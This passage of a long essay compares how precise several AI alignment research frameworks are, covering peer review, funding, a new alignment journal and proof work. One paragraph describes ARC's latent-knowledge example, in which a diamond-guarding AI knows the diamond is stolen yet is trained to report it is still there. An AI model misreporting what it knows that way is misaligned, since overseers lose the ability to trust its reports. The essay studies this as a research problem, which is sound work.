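Wentworth also distinguished work meant to find the truth from work meant to be defensible. Academics, in his account, have strong incentives to do the second kind. Someone with a good idea and a rough argument adds whatever assumptions will turn the argument into a complete proof, even if they fit reality badly. Experimenters similarly prefer a bulletproof result to one that would teach them more. He granted that defensibility helps somewhat in finding the truth, and he wanted others to understand his ideas well enough to help. But he saw little point in making mistakes easy to find where he didn't think the formality was right anyway.

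That last step is risky because the author decides which parts aren't worth checking. For instance, Wentworth's mistaken 2022 proof concerned a part of the theory that he had only sketched.

Erik Jenner, one of the reviewers, accepted much of this. He agreed that formalizing the wrong setting doesn't help much, and the reviewers had advised people to work on the open conceptual problems first. He and Wentworth disagreed about how much precision is best for someone who only wants the truth. Jenner thought more precision would lead to useful, true results faster. It seemed to him that Wentworth closely associated precision with answering the wrong questions, a danger Jenner thought researchers could avoid. He also pointed to the opposite failure, in which people think constantly about important problems but never produce anything concrete enough to use.

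The review itself supports Jenner on one point. Splitting the hypothesis into nine subclaims took no theorems, yet it revealed claims that Wentworth's usual summary left out, such as the claim that abstractions form a discrete set. The critic who wanted definitions from Turner also said this needn't mean hundreds of hours of proving theorems. So Wentworth's rule is a much better argument against early proofs than against early definitions.

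### Curing a disease nobody has caught

Adam Shimi, who has written several essays on how alignment researchers can gain knowledge, compares their task to curing a disease that doesn't exist yet. Scientists normally make a prediction and check it, while engineers try something, watch it fail and fix it. Neither method works directly on an AI that nobody has built, so alignment researchers have to borrow less familiar ways of reasoning. Shimi thinks this is why outsiders find the results so strange.

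One of Shimi's examples comes from theoretical computer science. Nobody has proved whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve, but researchers have proved that certain techniques can't settle the question. Anyone who proposes a proof can first check whether it relies only on those techniques. Shimi thinks the orthogonality thesis, the claim that an AI's intelligence doesn't determine its goals, has a similar use. Even though it isn't literally true in every case, it exposes the gap in the argument that a sufficiently clever AI would realize what people want and therefore do it.

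So an informal argument can serve a specific purpose. But Shimi (2022), in *Epistemological Vigilance for Alignment*, also warned that nothing hampers science and engineering like unchecked assumptions. Sociologists, for instance, may trust a randomized survey without noticing that it assumes the details of who knows whom don't matter. They can check that assumption later by mapping the friendships, but people who study future AI can't do the equivalent, so they have more reason than most to write their assumptions down.

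Similarly, the claim that alignment is pre-paradigmatic may excuse informality, but it doesn't show that informality is unavoidable. Kosoy and Appel began infra-Bayesianism in 2020, about when Wentworth began his work on abstraction in the same unsettled field, and they started with exact definitions. Wentworth could reply that their definitions may be the wrong ones, which is roughly what critics of infra-Bayesianism suspect.

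### Thurston and the missing proof

The classic defence of understanding ahead of proof is the mathematician William Thurston's 1993 essay *On proof and progress in mathematics*. Thurston argued that mathematicians succeed when they help people think more clearly, and that theorems are only part of this. In his experience, mathematics is reliable mainly because people think critically about ideas, and much less because they check formal steps. He pointed out that experts had come to believe Andrew Wiles's new proof of Fermat's Last Theorem because of its high-level ideas, long before anyone could check the details. They were right about the ideas, but the proof had a serious gap that took about a year to repair.

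Thurston compared two periods of his career. As a young man, he proved a series of striking theorems about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers, and published the main ones in the usual dense style. Within a couple of years, people were leaving the field. Mathematicians advised students to avoid it because Thurston was "cleaning it out", although he thought plenty of good questions remained.

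When Thurston moved on to three-dimensional spaces, he conjectured that all of them have a certain geometric structure, and proved it for a large class called Haken manifolds. This time he concentrated on teaching his way of thinking instead of hurrying to publish every proof, and sent notes to a mailing list that grew to about 1,200 people. Some seminars spent three weeks filling in the details of a single section of the notes. The subject flourished, and others found their own proofs.

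Thurston was slow to publish a theorem he had already proved, so his case is a weaker precedent for Wentworth than it looks. He described having "a clear and complete flow of ideas, including details", which he had tested against independent information. He also said that he did not want weaker standards of proof and would have liked mathematicians to take more care. Wentworth, by contrast, said in 2023 that he didn't think he had all the right pieces yet. Thurston's example supports explaining an idea before publishing the proof, but gives much less support to announcing a result before proving it.

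*Mathematical Illustration* (2026) adds that people often forget what Thurston was responding to. In *Theoretical mathematics*, Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn had used his theorem as one of their cautionary tales, describing it as a grand insight whose full proof never appeared and which many researchers found a roadblock. Their explanation was that whoever announces a theorem gets the credit, so others have little reason to do the hard work of proving it, and the result can be a "dead area".

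Jaffe and Quinn accepted speculation as long as authors labeled it, with "conjecture" in place of "theorem" and "supporting argument" in place of "proof". Some of the most productive guesses in mathematics, such as the Weil conjectures, were labeled as conjectures from the start. One contributor to *Responses to "Theoretical Mathematics"* still found their view of the subject "sanitized", and argued that mathematics would have been poorer without Euler's wildly divergent series or Ramanujan's insights. In *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"*, Jaffe and Quinn suggested that Thurston's account might suit other sciences better, because they have weaker tools for making results reliable.

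The natural abstraction work includes an example of each approach. Nobody wrote out the details of Wentworth's sketches of two theorems for about a year and a half. He and Lorell openly labelled another problem as unsolved and offered a bounty for it, and Gillen and Harwood took it up within months. Jaffe and Quinn would have predicted this difference, though the money and the narrower question may have mattered more than the label.

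### One theory too early, one too late

Turner's first power-seeking theorems are the clearest case here of formalizing too early. A critic told him that it was misguided to think about optimal policies, and gave the example of arranging human neurons in the best possible way for reproductive success. People with such brains would probably be born knowing an enormous amount, but we learn nothing from this about how actual people behave. Turner, who spent thousands of hours thinking about optimal policies, disagreed at first. He later wrote that the critic had been right, and that ignoring the point was a serious error that had made his work much less useful.

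Wentworth's rule would have been good advice in this case, but the theorems still had advantages over an informal version. A safety researcher told Turner that they had not understood the power-seeking work until he wrote a paper about it, and couldn't tell what shard theory claimed because it had no such paper. Exactness also made the mistake easier to identify, since the word "optimal" was in the definitions.

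Jaffe and Quinn cite the Italian school of algebraic geometry as a case where formality came too late. The school collapsed after a generation of brilliant but loosely argued work. Other mathematicians couldn't tell which results were reliable, so even the correct ones lost much of their value. The subject recovered slowly, and in 1946 the mathematician André Weil still felt he had to defend his interest in it.

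### Too few observations

The commenter on *The Plan − 2025 Update* who accused Wentworth of jumping from a few examples to a general theory borrowed the objection from Francis Bacon, who thought the followers of Aristotle had done this when they should have worked up to general principles gradually. The commenter saw the same mistake in natural latents, which treat a particular solid object and a category such as "tree" as the same sort of thing. Students of formal semantics learn to separate the two at the very beginning. The commenter had spent five months studying language and had tried to sort abstractions into types, but considered even that too abstract and thought the next step was to study particular words in great detail.

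Another reader compared looking for a formula for good concepts to looking for a formula for a strong economy. Many ideas go into a strong economy, and no single one explains it.

If these readers are right, Wentworth and his reviewers were arguing about the wrong thing, because the theory lacks observations and more precise theorems would not help. The update does offer a source of observations, since Wentworth and Lorell can check their mathematics against many ordinary physical systems if abstractions really are natural. But most of their published examples are simple, such as gases, gears and coin flips.

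Simple examples can be useful. Galileo learned a great deal about motion in general from balls rolling down ramps, because falling bodies have a lot in common once friction is removed. Whether concepts also have a lot in common is an empirical question that careful definitions can't answer.

### Six years of milestones

A defender can say "it's early" every year, so the explanation needs a test. If informality is an early stage, a framework should become more precise over time, and its developers should drop claims that fail.

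| Year | Natural abstraction | Shard theory |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Proof sketch of the Telephone Theorem | |
| 2022 | Mention of a proof about resampling, which was wrong | Definition of a shard in words; Chan's nine theses |
| 2023 | Full proofs of two theorems, by the reviewers; start of the main work on natural latents | Forecasts and results for the maze network |
| 2024 | Counterexample to robustness; first paper on natural latents | Follow-up study that leaves the definition open |
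| 2025 | Paper with full proofs and error bounds; a false proof of a related result | No agreed mathematical definition |
| 2026 | Lean proof of that result | Reference entry that still defines shards in words |

The mathematical half of the natural abstraction work fits the explanation well. It moved from infinite limits to explicit error bounds, and Wentworth gave up several claims, including that low-dimensional summaries were basically proven. Wentworth and Lorell also called their own 2024 paper mediocre, because its guarantees came with an ugly and confusing caveat, and they rewrote it around a cleaner definition. Readers have also kept improving the Lean result, reducing the constant from 1,771 to below 7, and a computer-assisted proof shows that it must be above 2.

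The half about minds has changed much less, and the 2025 update still describes it as wide open. "Early stage" is a good description of the other half's history, but after about six years it is a less convincing one for the half about minds.

Shard theory fits this pattern less well. *The Shard Theory of Human Values*, an October 2022 summary by CHAI, the Berkeley centre where Turner worked, described shards as "contextually activated influences on decision-making". A reference entry on the forum, *Shard Theory*, last edited in January 2026, calls them "contextually activated, behavior-steering computations". The newer definition is slightly more specific about where shards are, but includes no procedure for finding one.

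*A framework and open questions for game theoretic shard modeling* noted that there was no way to attach numbers to shard theory's concepts, which made it hard to prove any explanation in terms of shards wrong. A later forum post proposed a definition that someone could program. Reinforcement learning changes a network's parameters in many small updates, and the post suggested sorting those updates into overlapping groups with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks large lists of numbers into recurring patterns. The pattern behind each group would be a shard. The author admitted that parts of this definition were somewhat arbitrary, and that the updates might be too large to store or too varied to break down. But the definition is specific enough that it could fail when tested, and the post ended by suggesting that somebody try it.

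The comparison isn't entirely fair to shard theory. Wentworth has kept working on abstraction throughout, while Turner stopped developing shard theory in writing after the introductory material and turned to experiments. That pause excuses shard theory's lack of progress towards precision, but it also means the theory is better described as unfinished than as early. Anyone who calls a framework early could make the claim more useful by naming something that should be exact in two years.

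### Less time and cheaper proofs

Geometers proved Thurston's full conjecture about ten years after his essay, and the delay did no serious harm. A theory of alignment that takes another ten years may come too late.

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, argued in 2025 that making very capable AI safe could take a huge amount of work in a short time, and that human researchers are too slow and too few to do it alone. He therefore wants AI systems to do much of the research, and is most optimistic about work that people can check with experiments or formal methods. People mostly have to evaluate conceptual work by thinking about it, and they already disagree about which existing alignment research is any good. If Carlsmith is right, informal frameworks are among the hardest research to hand over to AI systems.

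In the 2025 update, Wentworth drew a different conclusion from the same worry. He expected to give some work to AI if time was short, but thought human understanding would remain the main bottleneck, because somebody has to be able to tell real progress from slop. He and Lorell therefore planned to stay with foundational questions until very late. Wentworth also argued that engineering by trial and error works well mostly where a solid theory already exists to narrow the search. There are exceptions, such as the useful steam engines people built long before they had thermodynamics. But those engineers could try again after a boiler burst, and Wentworth's argument is stronger where a first mistake might leave no chance to try again. One commenter replied that he and Lorell didn't seem to be making much progress compared with how close they had said they were.

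Proofs have become much easier to produce. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) describes a February 2026 challenge that gave entrants one week to have their AI models solve ten research-level questions. Lorell's valid proof took about a month with language models, while the failed one took most of four months. In August 2026, Lorell wrote that the method had already brought large benefits and that the experiments with it would continue.

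This weakens part of Wentworth's argument for waiting. Suppose only one definition in five survives, and a full proof takes three months. Someone who proves a theorem about every definition spends 15 months for each theorem that lasts, so it makes sense to sketch first. If a model can produce each proof in a week, that time falls to five weeks. The proofs that don't last may also be useful, because a failed proof can show what is wrong with a definition.

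Making proofs easier to produce doesn't help anyone choose a definition, though, and a researcher with a bad one can now prove many more theorems about it. The proofs also don't necessarily bring understanding. Thurston noticed this when a computer helped to prove that four colours are enough for any map. He thought mathematicians were uneasy about that proof mainly because they wanted to understand why the theorem was true, and much less because they doubted it. Lorell's proof has left readers in a similar position. A correct proof is enough for anyone who only wants to rely on the theorem. But Wentworth and Lorell are trying to find the next definition, and knowing why the last result holds would help them a great deal.

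## How much outside checking do these frameworks get, and what does it change?

Lean checked Lorell's proof, but most of what these researchers write has only human readers. Another explanation for the informality is that too few people read the work closely enough to force anyone to be exact. If so, frameworks should become more exact after a close reading. Several have had one, so this prediction can be tested.

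### What different readers catch

Most scrutiny comes as comments under forum posts, which anyone can write quickly and which come from whoever is most interested. Byrnes, for example, got a comment from a reader who knew the research on animals that had never seen anything. Comments are good for catching conflicts with what readers already know, but much worse for catching mistakes that take days to find. When Wentworth and Lorell announced their false proof in August 2025, three readers responded without questioning the faulty lemma.

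Once a year, LessWrong's users also nominate, review and vote on posts from an earlier year. For the posts of 2021, the organisers asked alignment researchers to treat this as a trial of proper review for their field. *Review AI alignment posts to help figure out how to make a proper AI Alignment review* mentions 88 nominated alignment posts. It says nobody had set up anything more official, partly because people in a pre-paradigmatic field find it hard to agree on standards of quality.

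Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, had often complained that alignment work was confused or stated points without arguing for them. But he doubted reviews would help, because he thought reviewers would have to be better thinkers than the authors. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research agreed. Someone pointed out that reviewers only need to make different mistakes from the author. Shah accepted this but still expected reviewers to miss the problems and repeat old arguments about whether the work was worth doing. In another comment on the same post, someone predicted that the reviews would handle details badly, because forum comments already did and typical commenters didn't know enough machine learning to judge a technical paper.

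The natural latents episode gives some support to both sides. Gillen and Harwood presumably knew the theory less well than its inventors, but they still found the flaw. They did so by working through the proof for about 20 hours, which is far more time than a yearly vote requires.

Peers have also written a few long critical reviews, which can catch gaps between what an author claims in English and what the theorems prove. Both 2023 reviews of the natural abstraction work found such gaps. A bounty is much narrower, since it pays for the answer to one question and can't establish whether that question was worth asking. It can still attract careful readers, as the natural latents bounty did.

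Conference review has limits too. NeurIPS accepted Turner's first power-seeking paper, but acceptance didn't settle whether optimal policies were the right thing to study or stop readers from overstating the results.

### What grant managers look at

A grant manager's decision can matter more than any review because it affects whether the author can keep working, but the decision is rarely a technical check. At the rate of applications in early 2023, spending 20 hours on each one would have taken the Long-Term Future Fund's managers 1,800 hours a month, the full-time work of about 11 people.

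Grant applicants offer references and forum posts. One forum commenter who had talked to funders thought most grant decisions in AI safety rested on superficial markers, though this is a second-hand impression. Wentworth has a higher opinion of the funders. He argued that they understood the problem well enough to take it seriously before most people did, so they can direct money towards useful work. But recognizing that a problem matters takes much less expertise than judging a proof about it.

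The fund's managers expressed different views on exactness. Gleave favoured funding attempts at formal definitions, while Habryka regretted how formal the power-seeking work looked.

The prospect of a test has helped attract funding, since the fund's 2021 grant to Wentworth was for tools to test his hypothesis. Two years later there had still been no major experiment, but his funding continued. By 2025, when the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended a much larger sum, he had new theorems, so evaluators could reasonably have thought he had used the time well.

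In *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees: How did they do?* (2021), Nuño Sempere used public information to compare each grant's results with what one might have hoped for. He found too little information to judge about a quarter of the 23 grants. This is a useful check on whether grantees did the work, but it doesn't hold the work to a particular standard of precision, so someone who promised exploratory essays and wrote good ones could do as well as someone who proved a theorem.

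### From three volunteers to a journal

In February 2021, in *Suggestions of posts on the AF to review*, Adam Shimi asked forum users which posts to review. In *Reviews for the Alignment Forum*, Shimi, Collman and Perret wanted to find out what peer review for alignment would look like. They summarised a post, identified the hypotheses it relied on, and discussed its relevance to the field. Their first review covered a post about what AI could do with a trillion times more computing power. Jérémy Perret wrote the second, on a research agenda by Abram Demski. Neither covered any of the six frameworks, although what Chan later produced for shard theory is much like the lists of hypotheses in these reviews.

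One reader worried that public reviews would upset authors and discourage them from writing, and pointed out that academic review is usually private. A member of the project replied that anyone who publishes on an open forum should value a thoughtful review, but agreed that authors should hear about it beforehand.

Seb Farquhar, a machine-learning researcher who had also been thinking about how to get more reviewing done, expected reviewing to sharpen people's writing and catch some errors. He thought alignment researchers avoided existing venues partly because those venues have few expert reviewers in the field and a good turnaround is four months.

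Building a new venue didn't immediately solve either problem. The ILIAD conference on mathematical approaches to alignment had about 120 attendees in 2024, and its organisers published nine of the papers. In *Proceedings of ILIAD* (2025) they admit that publication took more than eight months, when it should have taken two at most. They had randomly assigned two papers to everyone who submitted one, so people often reviewed work outside their expertise.

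With support from ILIAD, Jess Riedel and Dan MacKinlay then started the Alignment Journal. MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues (2026) announced in *The Alignment Journal* on 22 October that the journal was open for submissions. *An alignment journal features and policies* argues that every existing venue fails in some way. Traditional journals are slow and often unfamiliar with the alignment literature. Machine-learning conferences rush their reviewers and put too much weight on short-term gains in capability. Forums are fast, but only the most popular posts reliably get a close reading from experts.

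The journal pays its reviewers. One proposed scale starts at $100 plus $20 a page, doubles this for an excellent review, and adds $100 for each week the review is early. Reviewers are anonymous during the discussion, which stays confidential. If the journal accepts the paper, it plans to publish the reviewers' names by default. The journal acknowledges in its plan that a reviewer could still unfairly get a good paper rejected without anyone finding out who did it.

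For each accepted paper, one reviewer also writes a public summary of its strengths, weaknesses and conditions, because readers learn only that the paper was accepted when reviews are confidential. In a trial at the second ILIAD conference, Daniel Herrmann wrote one for a paper by Demski on decision theory. He warned that the theorems rest on strong assumptions, and that readers hoping for new mathematics may be disappointed because the contribution is mainly conceptual. A similar summary of Turner's first paper, stating that the theorems covered optimal policies and not trained networks, might have prevented some of the misreading.

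### Which frameworks would the journal check?

According to *The Alignment Journal organization personnel and scope*, a submission should make a claim that would still matter if any particular model or dataset disappeared. A conceptual argument qualifies if it is "precise enough to be wrong". The journal also wants refutations and accounts of formalization attempts that failed for a clear reason. Gillen and Harwood's work on the resampling lemma would fit well.

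Natural latents, infra-Bayesianism and belief-state geometry would also qualify for the journal. But the editors reject agenda essays without review unless they make a strong technical or conceptual contribution, which could exclude the posts that introduced shard theory. The editors are also unlikely to review cognitive science for now, so much of Byrnes's work may not qualify. The journal will probably help most with the frameworks that are already the most precise.

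It isn't fully outside the field either. Kosoy is one of its eight senior editors. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which provided seed money for Simplex, is paying for the first year, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund has added funding. The board also includes people with strong careers elsewhere, such as the neuroscientist Andrew Saxe and the Stanford reinforcement learning researcher Benjamin Van Roy.

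Authors must first post their paper on arXiv or one of four other preprint sites. Since October 2026, arXiv has limited each submitter to two papers a month. The limit should make little difference to people like Wentworth and Lorell, who have written about one paper a year on natural latents. An older arXiv rule requires some first-time submitters to get an endorsement from an established author, and this is more likely to be a problem for a newcomer with no academic contacts.

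In late October, the Alignment Journal website listed four papers under review, none of them about the frameworks compared here. The four papers needed nine reviewers in total and had three, and two of the papers had no reviewers at all. It's too early to say whether the payments work.

### A small community that trusts itself

In a 2024 study of the AI safety community in *First Monday*, Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues argue that the community's ways of recruiting people and producing knowledge reinforce each other through forums, forecasting, research and prize competitions. David Thorstad, a philosopher who has criticised effective altruists for relying too heavily on unreviewed writing, argues in *What Power-Seeking Theorems Do Not Show* (2024) that the leading power-seeking theorems face five challenges.

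Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes funders and researchers who live and work in the same few places and are often friends or partners. It warns that they may mistake groupthink for truth. Transformer is part of this community too, since its main funder is Coefficient Giving. Language processing researchers complained that newcomers to AI safety skip academic venues and then reinvent existing methods. Alex Altair, whose group Dovetail hosted Gillen and Harwood's project, told Transformer that taking on someone he already knows is much easier than vetting a stranger.

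Soares and the mathematician who reviewed infra-Bayesianism were both insiders, and both were critical, so insularity does not appear to have softened the reviews of these frameworks. Insiders do seem to lack knowledge from other fields, such as the behaviour genetics that a professor of evolutionary psychology brought to shard theory. This supports Shah's concession that a useful reviewer mainly needs to make different mistakes.

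The first argument for forums is speed. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, said that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which at the frontier of AI is like three years elsewhere. Gillen and Harwood reported the flaw about eight weeks after the false proof appeared, and Lorell published a partial repair about two weeks after that. Conference reviews would probably still have been pending by then, and few reviewers would have spent 20 hours on one paper's lemma.

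Other reasons for avoiding conferences are weaker. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, wrote in 2023 that researchers outside academia tended to tell him that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, that they didn't know how to write machine-learning papers, and that they were too busy.

Wentworth has a more principled objection to letting a large field set the standards, which is that the median researcher determines which ideas succeed, even when the best researchers know better. For instance, the best psychologists knew enough statistics to recognise bad studies, but the field still filled up with studies that failed to replicate. If most reviewers can't tell good alignment work from bad, their approval will mislead people. This is a fair worry about journals, but it also applies to forum votes, since a typical voter is no more expert than a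 typical reviewer.

### Did close readings make the frameworks more exact?

| Framework | Closest outside readings | What happened afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Natural abstraction | Two long reviews in 2023; Gillen and Harwood's check in 2025 | Error bounds for finite cases; a valid proof of the conjecture; little change in the claim about minds |
| Shard theory | Chan's nine theses in 2022 and several critiques | Forecasts and results for one network; the definition of a shard is still in words |
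| Infra-Bayesianism | A long critical review in 2023 | New regret bounds in 2024 and 2025, for a theory that was already exact |
| Power-seeking theorems | Conference review and criticism of the focus on optimal policies | Theorems about agents that aren't optimal, again from an exact start |
| Brain-like AGI | Comments from readers and colleagues | Corrections to particular claims, still mostly in words |

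Belief-state geometry is missing from the table because it began with an exact prediction, which came from the physics and not from reviewers.

The natural abstraction work fits the explanation best, but the reviewers deserve only part of the credit. Wentworth already knew in 2023 that he needed a theory for finite distances, and he might have produced natural latents without their prompting. The resampling lemma is stronger evidence that outside checking matters, because Wentworth and Lorell had explained away the warning signs and could have kept building on a false result if a careful outsider hadn't checked it.

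Shard theory is the main problem for the explanation. Critics asked for the definitions it lacked, and Turner agreed that it needed to be more precise but moved on to experiments without supplying them. Reviewers can identify a missing definition, but someone still has to develop it.

Precise work also gets more checking that leads to a definite result, because it is easier to check. Gillen and Harwood could spend 20 useful hours on the lemma because it was a specific inequality, which a single example could refute. A reader who spent 20 hours on the claim that shards bid for plans would mostly end up with several possible interpretations of it. Too little scrutiny is therefore a good explanation for why errors and overconfident summaries survived for months or years, but a much weaker one for why some frameworks never acquired definitions.

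### Who has the time?

*Disagreements about Alignment* argues that the field can't wait for its disputes to resolve on their own, because many of them are about AI that nobody can experiment on yet. The essay proposes that researchers state their assumptions more clearly and that separate teams try to find flaws in them. A team would contact a framework's author only after finding a flaw that seemed worth discussing, so the author would lose little time. The essay acknowledges that it is hard to find people who understand someone else's agenda well enough to attack it.

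Very few experts are able to check these frameworks, and they are mostly the people working on them. Some experts review other people's research, but privately. Shah said he gives researchers feedback on papers he is more optimistic about, but that making it public would take perhaps ten times as much work, because he would have to write for readers with very different backgrounds and would hold himself to a higher standard.

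Payment might persuade more people to review this work. The Alignment Journal's founders think it reasonable to spend about $3,000 per paper on reviewers, given that a typical American research paper costs $50,000–200,000 to produce. On their proposed scale, an excellent review of a 20-page paper, delivered two weeks early, would earn $1,500, including a $300 bonus for writing the public summary. That would be $75 an hour if the review took 20 hours. Wentworth's expected income in 2021 was about $45 an hour, assuming a 2,000-hour year, so the journal's best rate could compete with a grant.

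Twenty hours was enough for Gillen and Harwood because they were looking at one proof. The mathematician who reviewed infra-Bayesianism in 2023 had first spent three and a half months on the fellowship, or about 600 hours. The $1,500 paid for the review comes to about $2.50 an hour over that time.

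## Do individuals formalize less than teams and institutions?

Outsiders rarely have 600 hours to study someone else's framework, and the people who develop the frameworks may also lack time and help. A third explanation for the informality is therefore that researchers working alone on short grants can't reach exact definitions, proofs and tests, because they have no collaborator with the skills they lack, no equipment for experiments, and no time for proofs that take months. If so, teams and institutes that study similar questions should produce more exact work, and an independent researcher's work should become more exact once they get a colleague or longer funding.

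### What independent researchers say they lack

In *Why I'm not yet a full-time technical alignment researcher*, an aspiring researcher wishes for a partner "who knows more formalisms than I do" and could help with mathematics and writing. The writer admits this sounds a little like wanting to have the ideas while someone else does the work. *My trial period as an independent alignment researcher* recommends shared projects because nobody wants to look lazy in front of a partner. One grant maker was glad to fund people who weren't quite ready for a job at an organization, but hesitated to have many of them work independently for long, because organizations offer structure and mentorship.

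A grant to one person can still fund collaborative work. In 2021 the Long-Term Future Fund gave Adam Shimi $60,000 for a year of independent research in collaboration with Evan Hubinger, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* argues that outsiders often find it difficult to do research that needs the most advanced models and a lot of computing power, but that AI companies have no particular advantage in many other kinds of research. Most experiments on the frameworks compared here used small networks. A shortage of computing power may have delayed some tests, but defining a shard doesn't require any.

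The complaints about time are the most convincing. Grant applications took Wentworth little time, but others have had more trouble. *I'm leaving AI alignment* describes nine months of funding between January 2019 and January 2020, after which two funds turned the writer down. Even during the funded months, the writer spent some time on accounts and taxes and had to save some of the money for periods without a grant. *My trial period as an independent alignment researcher* reports that its writer also failed to get a grant and signed up to deliver food while waiting for other answers.

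Wentworth and Lorell worked for most of four months on a proof that failed. A proof that took that long would use up almost half of a nine-month grant.

Jobs at institutes can disappear too. In 2024 MIRI closed its agent foundations team, which worked on the mathematical theory of ideal reasoners. Abram Demski wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024) that the decision process, and then grant applications and job hunting, had taken up much of the research time in the first half of the year.

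This evidence shows that independent researchers face obstacles, but not that the obstacles make their work informal. People with secure jobs might be just as informal about the same questions.

### Two institutes and a company

MIRI's *Logical Induction* (2016) fits the explanation. It has five authors, and MIRI describes Scott Garrabrant as the primary one. It deals with how to assign probabilities to unsettled mathematical claims, such as whether a very distant digit of π is a 7.

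"Logical Induction" describes a market with a share in every claim, where a share pays $1 if its claim turns out to be true. The prices count as good probabilities if no trader with a reasonably fast strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. For example, if no such trader can find a pattern in the distant digits of π, shares in "this digit is a 7" should end up costing about 10 cents. Garrabrant and colleagues gave an algorithm that meets this definition and proved many of its properties. The algorithm is far too slow to use, but the definition is exact. Appel and Kosoy's regret bounds for infra-Bayesian learners use a similar market.

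The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that Paul Christiano founded, fits the explanation much less well. Its 2021 report on eliciting latent knowledge describes an AI that guards a diamond and predicts what a security camera will show. A thief could take the diamond and put a photograph of it in front of the camera. The AI might know that the diamond is gone, but if people judge its answers by watching the video, training rewards it for answering that the diamond is still there. ARC wanted a training method that would make the AI report what it knows. The report proposes several methods and gives a situation in which each could fail, but it doesn't define in general what it means for a network to know something.

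In 2022 ARC published *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence*, on what it calls heuristic arguments. Suppose two complicated circuits each output 1 on 30% of inputs. Someone who knows of no connection between them would guess that both output 1 on 9% of inputs, and would revise the guess on learning that they share a component. ARC wanted a general procedure for making and revising such estimates. It listed properties the procedure should have, but left open whether any procedure could have them all. Although ARC had several strong mathematicians and steady funding, the central concepts in both projects still lacked definitions.

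Jonathan Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind have proved theorems about what a capable agent must know about the world, a question close to Wentworth's. In a 2024 paper, Richens and Tom Everitt show that an agent that copes with a wide enough range of changes to its environment must have learned roughly what causes what in that environment. In a 2025 paper with two other co-authors, they show that an agent that can achieve a wide range of goals requiring many steps must contain a predictive model of its environment.

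To illustrate the second proof, suppose pressing a lever opens a door 70% of the time. The experimenter tells an agent that the agent will press the lever 100 times, and offers it two goals, "the door opens at most $k$ times" and "the door opens more than $k$ times". An agent that picks the likelier goal will choose "more than" when $k$ is small and switch to "at most" when $k$ reaches about 70. The value of $k$ at the switch reveals the probability, so the agent's choices contain that part of the model. The theorem also covers agents that sometimes fail, which Turner's first power-seeking theorems did not. But it assumes an environment with finitely many states, all visible to the agent. It also doesn't establish where in a network the model is, or whether the model uses human concepts.

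Richens's team had an employer with enormous computing resources, but their main results are proofs, which don't need those resources. If the job helped, it probably did so by providing colleagues and secure time for research.

### One name on the paper

Sam Eisenstat's condensation, a mathematical theory of concepts with a single credited author, shows that individuals can formalize. Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions* lists it alongside Wentworth and Lorell's work. In *Elementary condensation*, Kirchner (2026) describes the 2025 paper as forty pages of mathematics.

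Eisenstat looks for a way to organize information so that particular questions can be answered by reading little text, whereas ordinary information theory looks for the shortest description of everything at once. Demski (2025), in *Condensation*, explains this with an information desk. Each notebook behind the desk has tags for the questions it helps to answer. A visitor may ask several questions at once, and the clerk fetches every notebook with a matching tag. The less text the clerk fetches in total, the better the information is organized.

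This example uses the two eight-bit strings whose first three bits are the same. A visitor may ask for either string or both. The table shows how many bits the clerk has to fetch.

| Notebooks | First string | Second string | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| One for everything | 13 | 13 | 13 |
| One for each string | 8 | 8 | 16 |
| One for the shared bits, one for the rest of each string | 8 | 8 | 13 |
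| Theoretical minimum | 8 | 8 | 13 |

Only the third arrangement reaches the minimum for every request. Eisenstat calls this a perfect condensation. In general, let $Y_A$ be the notebook whose tags are the set of questions $A$. For any set of questions $Q$ with answers $X_Q$, the cost is

$$\sum_{A\cap Q\neq\emptyset} H\big(Y_A \mid Y_B \text{ for all } B\supsetneq A\big)\;\ge\; H(X_Q).$$

Here $H$ is the average number of bits needed. Each notebook counts only for what it adds to the more general ones, since the clerk will already have fetched those.

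Eisenstat proved that any two perfect condensations of the same questions match, in the sense that each notebook in one, together with the more general notebooks above it, determines the corresponding set in the other. A second theorem covers imperfect condensations, with error terms. *A summary of condensation and its relation to natural latents* (Gillen and Chiang, 2026) showed that the agreement theorem for exact natural latents is a special case. In the example, the notebook for the shared bits holds the natural latent.

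Perfect condensation isn't always possible. Suppose there are two independent random bits and a third that records whether they differ. Any two of the three are independent, so no pair has common information to put in a shared notebook. But any two determine the third, so all three together contain only two bits of information. With three separate notebooks, a visitor who asks for everything has to read 3 bits, and any arrangement that saves the extra bit requires more reading for some smaller request.

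Demski also points out that the theory ignores how much computation is needed, and that people need to work through many more examples to see whether it picks out intuitively meaningful concepts. A commenter noticed that adding a variable that never changes makes two otherwise identical models count as different under the paper's definition. In *Research directions in condensation*, Eisenstat (2026) introduces a newer version, calls some choices in its definition somewhat arbitrary, and asks for less artificial examples than the biased-dice one given there. So condensation is as precise as natural latents, but at least as far from being tested on a trained network.

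The paper also isn't really the work of someone on a short personal grant. Eight years before it came out, MIRI (2017) announced that it had hired Eisenstat from Google, and MIRI's *Team* page still lists him. He had previously done research in mathematical logic. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $103,000 for his research programme in 2024, $593,000 in 2025 and $500,000 in 2026, with MIRI receiving all or part of the money each time. The 2025 sum exceeded the $488,000 that the fund recommended for Wentworth and Lorell together. Eisenstat also credits Kaarel Hänni and James Cook with some of the ideas behind the programme.

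### Comparing the groups

| Work | Credited to | Support | Exactness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical induction | Five people | Institute | Definition, algorithm and proofs |
| Latent knowledge and heuristic arguments | Teams of three | Institute | Examples and lists of desired properties; no general definition |
| World-model theorems | Two people, then four | AI company | Proofs |
| Condensation | One person | Institute and large grants | Proofs |
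| Natural latents | Two people | Personal grants | Proof sketches at first, later full proofs |
| Infra-Bayesianism | Two people | Grants, partly through an institute | Exact from the start |
| Shard theory | Two people | Doctoral study and a university fellowship | Definitions in words |

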